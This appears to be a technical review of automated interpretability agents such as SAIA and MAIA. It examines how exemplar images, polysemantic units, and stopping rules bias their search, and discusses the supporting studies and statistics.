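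The developers studied this problem by controlling the generator's bias. Using a tie detector that depends on men, they changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependency at every level but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. Because this test used only one model, it shows that such a bias can slow the search, but not how often it would make the search fail.

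In another test, they replaced half of the agent's prompts with empty ones, so the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach. But unrelated pictures are easy to spot. If the agent asks for a person in a tie and the generator draws only men, each picture matches the prompt, and the agent has to notice that the women are missing.

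When the image generator didn't produce what SAIA had requested, SAIA often edited one of the highest-scoring real images instead. Real images can therefore supply material for experiments as well as ideas for hypotheses. The developers noticed this behavior but don't report how often it happened or whether it improved the results.

### The missing comparison

The SAIA experiments don't isolate the effect of the exemplar action, because no version of the agent has to work without exemplars. The one-pass method has only exemplars, while SAIA, the MAIA-style agent and the group of ten can all retrieve exemplars and generate images. There is also no test of an agent without exemplars on Spawrious or in *AnyBottle*, where the agent receives exemplar evidence before every run.

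SAIA's test models would suit the missing comparison because their dependencies are known. Researchers would have to remove the retrieval function and also the ten real images that the agent sees when it reviews a failed conclusion, or the agent could see exemplars again after the first round. At no more than about $3 a run, testing all 130 models without exemplars would cost at most about $390 for each value of $\alpha$. The 30 models with reversed associations would be especially interesting, since an agent without photographs would have only its own expectations to guide its search.

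## Units with several triggers and searches that stop too early

An agent gets its first ideas about what to test from the exemplars, so it may never test anything missing from them. The risk is greatest with a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated concepts, because every exemplar can show the same trigger, the strongest one.

### A trigger missing from the top images

Suppose a unit has an activation of about 10 for trains, about 7 for dogs and 0 for everything else. The collection holds 50,000 photographs, of which 25 show trains and 200 show dogs. All 15 exemplars will show trains. The agent generates more images of trains, and these also give about 10. When it replaces the trains with buses, or generates tracks and stations without a train, the activation falls to 0. Every experiment supports "trains", and nothing prompts the agent to try a dog. The agent's description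 is well tested, but it leaves out the dogs, which appear in 200 of the 225 photographs that activate the unit.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues scored descriptions by the correlation between a unit's activations and the described concept. For this unit, "trains" scores 0.45, "dogs" scores 0.89, and "trains or dogs" scores 0.99, so leaving out either trigger lowers the score. If the agent could name only one trigger, "dogs" would be the better choice, even though dogs activate the unit less strongly.

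A larger collection would not help. If the original collection had contained only 10 trains, five dogs would have appeared among the exemplars. A collection of 1.2 million photographs with the same proportions would contain 600 trains, all ranked above the first dog.

In practice, activations vary within a concept, so the weaker trigger has a better chance of appearing among the exemplars. If the standard deviation were 1 for both trains and dogs, there would be roughly a 40% chance of at least one dog among the 15 exemplars. If the collection also had 6,000 dogs instead of 200, about four of the 15 would be dogs. The search is therefore most likely to miss triggers that are uncommon in the collection and never produce an unusually high activation.

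Some of the units that Rott Shaham and colleagues constructed have two triggers, such as one for "trains OR instruments". But a constructed unit's activation is a detector's confidence, which may be about as high for an instrument as for a train. The exemplars would then probably show both, which would make these units easier than the one in the example. The published judgments pool all the constructed units, so they don't show how MAIA did on those with two triggers.

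Instructions can also encourage an agent to stop at one concept. The prompt in *AnyBottle* describes the agent's task as "labeling one visual concept/neuron". That wording suits a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to only one thing, but it could lead the agent to overlook other triggers when a feature has several.

### SAIA's models with two dependencies

The developers of SAIA tested it on ten extra models, each with two dependencies. As they describe in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, they chose five objects and gave each a pair of attributes:

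- a bus that is red, or in a city
- a tie on a man, or in an office
- a bench made of wood, or on a beach
- a vase with flowers, or in a home
- an apron on a woman, or in a kitchen

For each object they built one model that needs both attributes for a high score and another that needs only one of them. The table shows how many of the five models each agent solved fully, partly or not at all:

| Model needs | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
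|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both attributes | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The paper reports that SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the models that needed both and in 20% of those that needed either, while the MAIA-style agent never found both. Each percentage is based on only five models, so one success changes it by 20 points. The 95% confidence interval for four successes out of five is about 28% to 99%. SAIA's lead on the models that needed both attributes is probably real, because if the two agents were equally good, all four successes in the ten runs would be SAIA's only 2.4% of the time. On the other models, one success against none is no evidence of a difference.

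The developers credit SAIA's self-check for the lead. Suppose the agent concludes that a model responds to wooden benches, when it responds only to wooden benches on a beach. The self-check generates ten images of wooden benches, most of them away from a beach, and those score low. The conclusion therefore fails, and the agent has to keep looking.

If either attribute is enough, the same incomplete conclusion passes, because all ten wooden benches score high and the ten benches made of other materials score low unless one is on a beach. The developers therefore suggest that the agents did badly on these models because they stopped after finding one attribute. They propose a tree-structured search that would force them to look for more.

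This explanation covers only the runs that found exactly one attribute. In three of the five models, neither SAIA nor the MAIA-style agent found either attribute. Another reason, according to the paper's appendix, is that the attributes were harder to isolate and the agent sometimes picked something that accompanied them. For the bench that could be wooden or on a beach, SAIA answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Traditional park benches are often wooden, so the answer was close but didn't identify the wood.

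Edits that change one attribute at a time also work badly on such a model:

| Bench | Score if both are needed | Score if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | High | High |
| Wooden, in a city | Low | High |
| Metal, on a beach | Low | High |
| Metal, in a city | Low | Low |

Suppose an agent starts from an image of a wooden bench on a beach. If a high score requires both the wood and the beach, changing either one lowers the score, and the agent learns that both matter. If either is enough, changing only one has no effect, and the agent may conclude that neither matters. Changing one attribute at a time is good practice for ruling out stray causes, but in this case it would hide the real ones. To find them, the agent has to change the material and the setting together, or start from a bench with only one of the attributes.

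### One strong image and an overly specific label

An agent can also stop too early because of an image it generated. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that people still need to steer MAIA away from confirmation bias and conclusions based on small samples. For example, the agent may generate a single image that activates the unit more than the exemplars do, then adopt an overly specific label to match that image.

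A record like this can easily be luck. The exemplars for the earlier necktie unit have activations of up to 11.4. If generated pictures of neckties average 9 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the agent generates 20 of them, at least one has about a 68% chance of beating every exemplar. If the top picture shows a spotted tie at a wedding and reaches 12.1, the agent might report "spotted ties at weddings", although any picture that came top would have had some details of its own.

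MAIA is instructed to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than in previous experiments, which makes this worse. The rule allows the change to "spotted ties at weddings", because 12.1 is a new high, but then blocks the correction, because plain ties at an office will usually score about 9.

In the example of trains and dogs, the same instruction would cause an agent to miss the second trigger even if it happened to test dogs. A generated image of a dog would have an activation of 7, well below the trains, so the agent would have to ignore it.

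A fixed threshold avoids both problems. SIEVE, the method from Ji and colleagues, sets its threshold at the level that only 1% of real images exceed. In the example, fewer than 0.5% of the photographs activate the unit at all, so a dog and a train would both pass. Plain and spotted ties probably would too, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the narrower label.

Asking a fresh model to describe the images, as MAIA can, wouldn't prevent the mistake about spotted ties, because the model would correctly report a spotted tie. The agent needs more pictures, perhaps ten of spotted ties and ten of plain ones. If the unit's average activation is similar for both groups, the spots don't matter.

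### Sampling from several activation ranges

An agent could find the dogs if its starting set included photographs from further down the ranking. The best evidence on what lies there comes from La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Their method describes each range of a unit's activations separately:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position of every image in a collection where people have outlined and named the contents. Discard the zeros.
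2. Divide the remaining activations into five ranges with k-means.
3. For each range, mark the positions whose activations fall inside it.
4. Find the formula of up to three concepts, joined by "and", "or" or "and not", that best matches the marked positions.

The measure of a match is intersection over union. If $M$ is the set of marked positions and $S$ is the set of positions that satisfy the formula $L$, then

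$$\text{IoU}(L) = \frac{|M \cap S|}{|M \cup S|}$$

with both counts added up over the whole collection. If a range covers 100 positions and a formula covers 80, with 30 in common, the score is 30/150, or 0.2.

An earlier method by Mu and Andreas searched for such formulas only in the top 0.5% of activations and took over an hour per unit. La Rosa and colleagues first estimate the highest score each formula could reach and skip those that can't have the top score. On average, this cut the number of formulas scored in full from about 39,700 to 129 per unit, and the time to less than two minutes.

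The researchers applied the method to the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. Another responded to streets at every level, in more specific contexts as the activation rose. After reading the formulas for 128 units, the researchers judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full activation range. Mu and Andreas had found this in 31% of units when they looked only at the highest activations.

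These figures suggest that a unit's top images leave out much of what it responds to, but the gap between the figures is probably exaggerated. La Rosa and colleagues say that the judgments are subjective. Five formulas also contain up to 15 concepts, against three for a single formula, so two concepts are more likely to look unrelated. The matches are also weak, with average scores of 0.09 in the highest range and 0.12 in the middle one, so many of the named concepts overlap only slightly with the activations they are meant to describe.

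The lowest activations seem of little use to an agent. In 93% of units, the formula for the lowest range was one like "black or blue or grey", which the method also returns for an untrained network. The share fell to 37% in the next range, 1% in the middle one and zero in the top two. For a broader starting set, an agent could therefore take its photographs from roughly the upper three ranges.

It should sort whole photographs, though, rather than positions within them. La Rosa and colleagues noticed that lower activations often occur around an object that produces higher ones. The sky around a train might have moderate activations without being a separate trigger. Because MAIA's tool takes the maximum over all positions, a photograph of a train would count once, at about 10. In the example, a photograph with a maximum of about 7 has to show a dog.

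La Rosa and colleagues didn't test an agent, and they leave using ranges with methods that write free descriptions to future research. Their results show that there is often something to find below the top images, but don't show whether an agent would find it.

### Grouping the images and restarting the search

When several triggers appear among the top images, grouping the images, as SIEVE does, can keep the triggers separate. For one unit of a vision transformer, SIEVE gave two distinct descriptions, while the methods it was compared with gave one.

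Ji and colleagues also ran SIEVE on a ResNet-50 without the clustering step, and the mean activation rate fell from 86.3% to 81.5%. This mean covers only the concepts that SIEVE keeps, so the difference shows that clustering produces cleaner concepts, not that it finds more of a unit's triggers.

Clustering also can't reveal a trigger that none of the images show. SIEVE starts from a unit's 20 top images, which in the example all show trains, so the clusters might separate steam engines from trams. With 225 images, the same step would easily separate trains from dogs. Researchers who start image optimisation from real images already cluster a hidden unit's top 1,000 images to find its facets. An agent could do the same and then run one search for each cluster, though this would take several times as much compute.

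Independent restarts are simpler, but SAIA did better than the best of ten separate MAIA-style agents. The developers didn't report results for the ten agents on the models with two dependencies. An exemplar search returns the same 15 images every time, so ten agents that begin with it all start from the same trains. If each has a 5% chance of trying a dog, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, but an evaluator that keeps only the best-scoring conclusion may then discard "dogs" in favour of "trains". Restarts would suit a polysemantic unit better if each began with a different group of images and the researcher kept every conclusion that passed its tests.

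The SAIA paper did measure how varied the agent's hypotheses were. The average CLIP-based similarity between two hypotheses about the same model was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the true descriptions of the 130 test models. The paper concludes that the agent explores a wide range of explanations. But hypotheses can be fairly varied and still all relate to one subject, as trains, tracks, smoke and stations do. Without a comparison with an agent that had seen no exemplars, the figures can't show whether the photographs narrowed the search.

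### Weak and suppressing images

Images that activate a unit weakly rarely reveal a second trigger, but they can show that a description is too broad. Ji and colleagues tested FALCON, a method that uses weakly activating images this way. Its mean activation rate on the ResNet-50 was 46.3%, below the 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, which doesn't use them this way. The two methods differ in many other respects, so this is only weak evidence against using such images to narrow descriptions.

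Images that suppress a unit are more promising when its activation can go below zero. In their macaque study, Lad and colleagues found that such images often shared a feature. La Rosa and colleagues found something similar in a DenseNet whose activations can be negative. Only 5% of its units had an uninformative formula for the most negative range, the same share as for the highest range, compared with 95% for the range around zero. An agent studying such a unit could reasonably start with images from both ends of its activation range.

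### Descriptions with several concepts

An agent that finds both triggers needs a way to report them. "Trains or dogs" would do, but it hides the difference in strength. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_k w_k\, c_k(x)$$

where $c_k(x)$ measures how far concept $k$ is present in image $x$ and $w_k$ is its weight. For the unit in the example, the description would be 10 times "train" plus 7 times "dog". They test a description by using it to predict the unit's activations on new images, so a missing trigger lowers the score whenever those images include it.

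The method ranked first in the crowd-sourced comparison with MAIA, but it could use only one concept per unit there, so the result doesn't show how much the extra concepts help.

### How much the highest activations matter

There is a reasonable case for ignoring weaker triggers. A unit affects the next layer through its activation multiplied by a weight, so a train that activates the unit at 10 influences the output more than a dog that activates it at 7. Ji and colleagues add that low activations may lead to ambiguous interpretations. If a description has room for only one concept, the strongest trigger seems the natural choice.

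But many images with lower activations can together contribute more than a few images with the highest. In the example, the 25 trains contribute 250 to the unit's total activation over the collection, and the 200 dogs contribute 1,400, or 85% of it. Oikarinen and Weng report a similar imbalance in real networks, where the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. They also found that the images behind lower activations are often very different from the top images, and that the top images alone don't reliably predict them.

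La Rosa and colleagues measured the effect on a network's decisions. They masked one range of activations at a time and counted how many of the network's predictions changed:

| Masked activations | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |

They presumably masked all the units at once, since masking a single unit would be unlikely to change one prediction in eight. Masking the top 0.5% of activations changed almost as many predictions as masking the whole highest range, which includes them, so the very highest activations do have an unusually large effect for their number. But masking any of the next three ranges changed nearly as many predictions, and an exemplar search would show an agent none of those activations.

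Missing a unit's weaker trigger may not matter to someone who wants a short diagram label such as "trains", but it matters to someone checking whether a classifier uses a sensitive attribute, particularly if that trigger is common. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, although the formulas for that range were nearly always uninformative. Some of what affects a network's decisions may therefore have no short description for an agent to find, even with a broader starting set.
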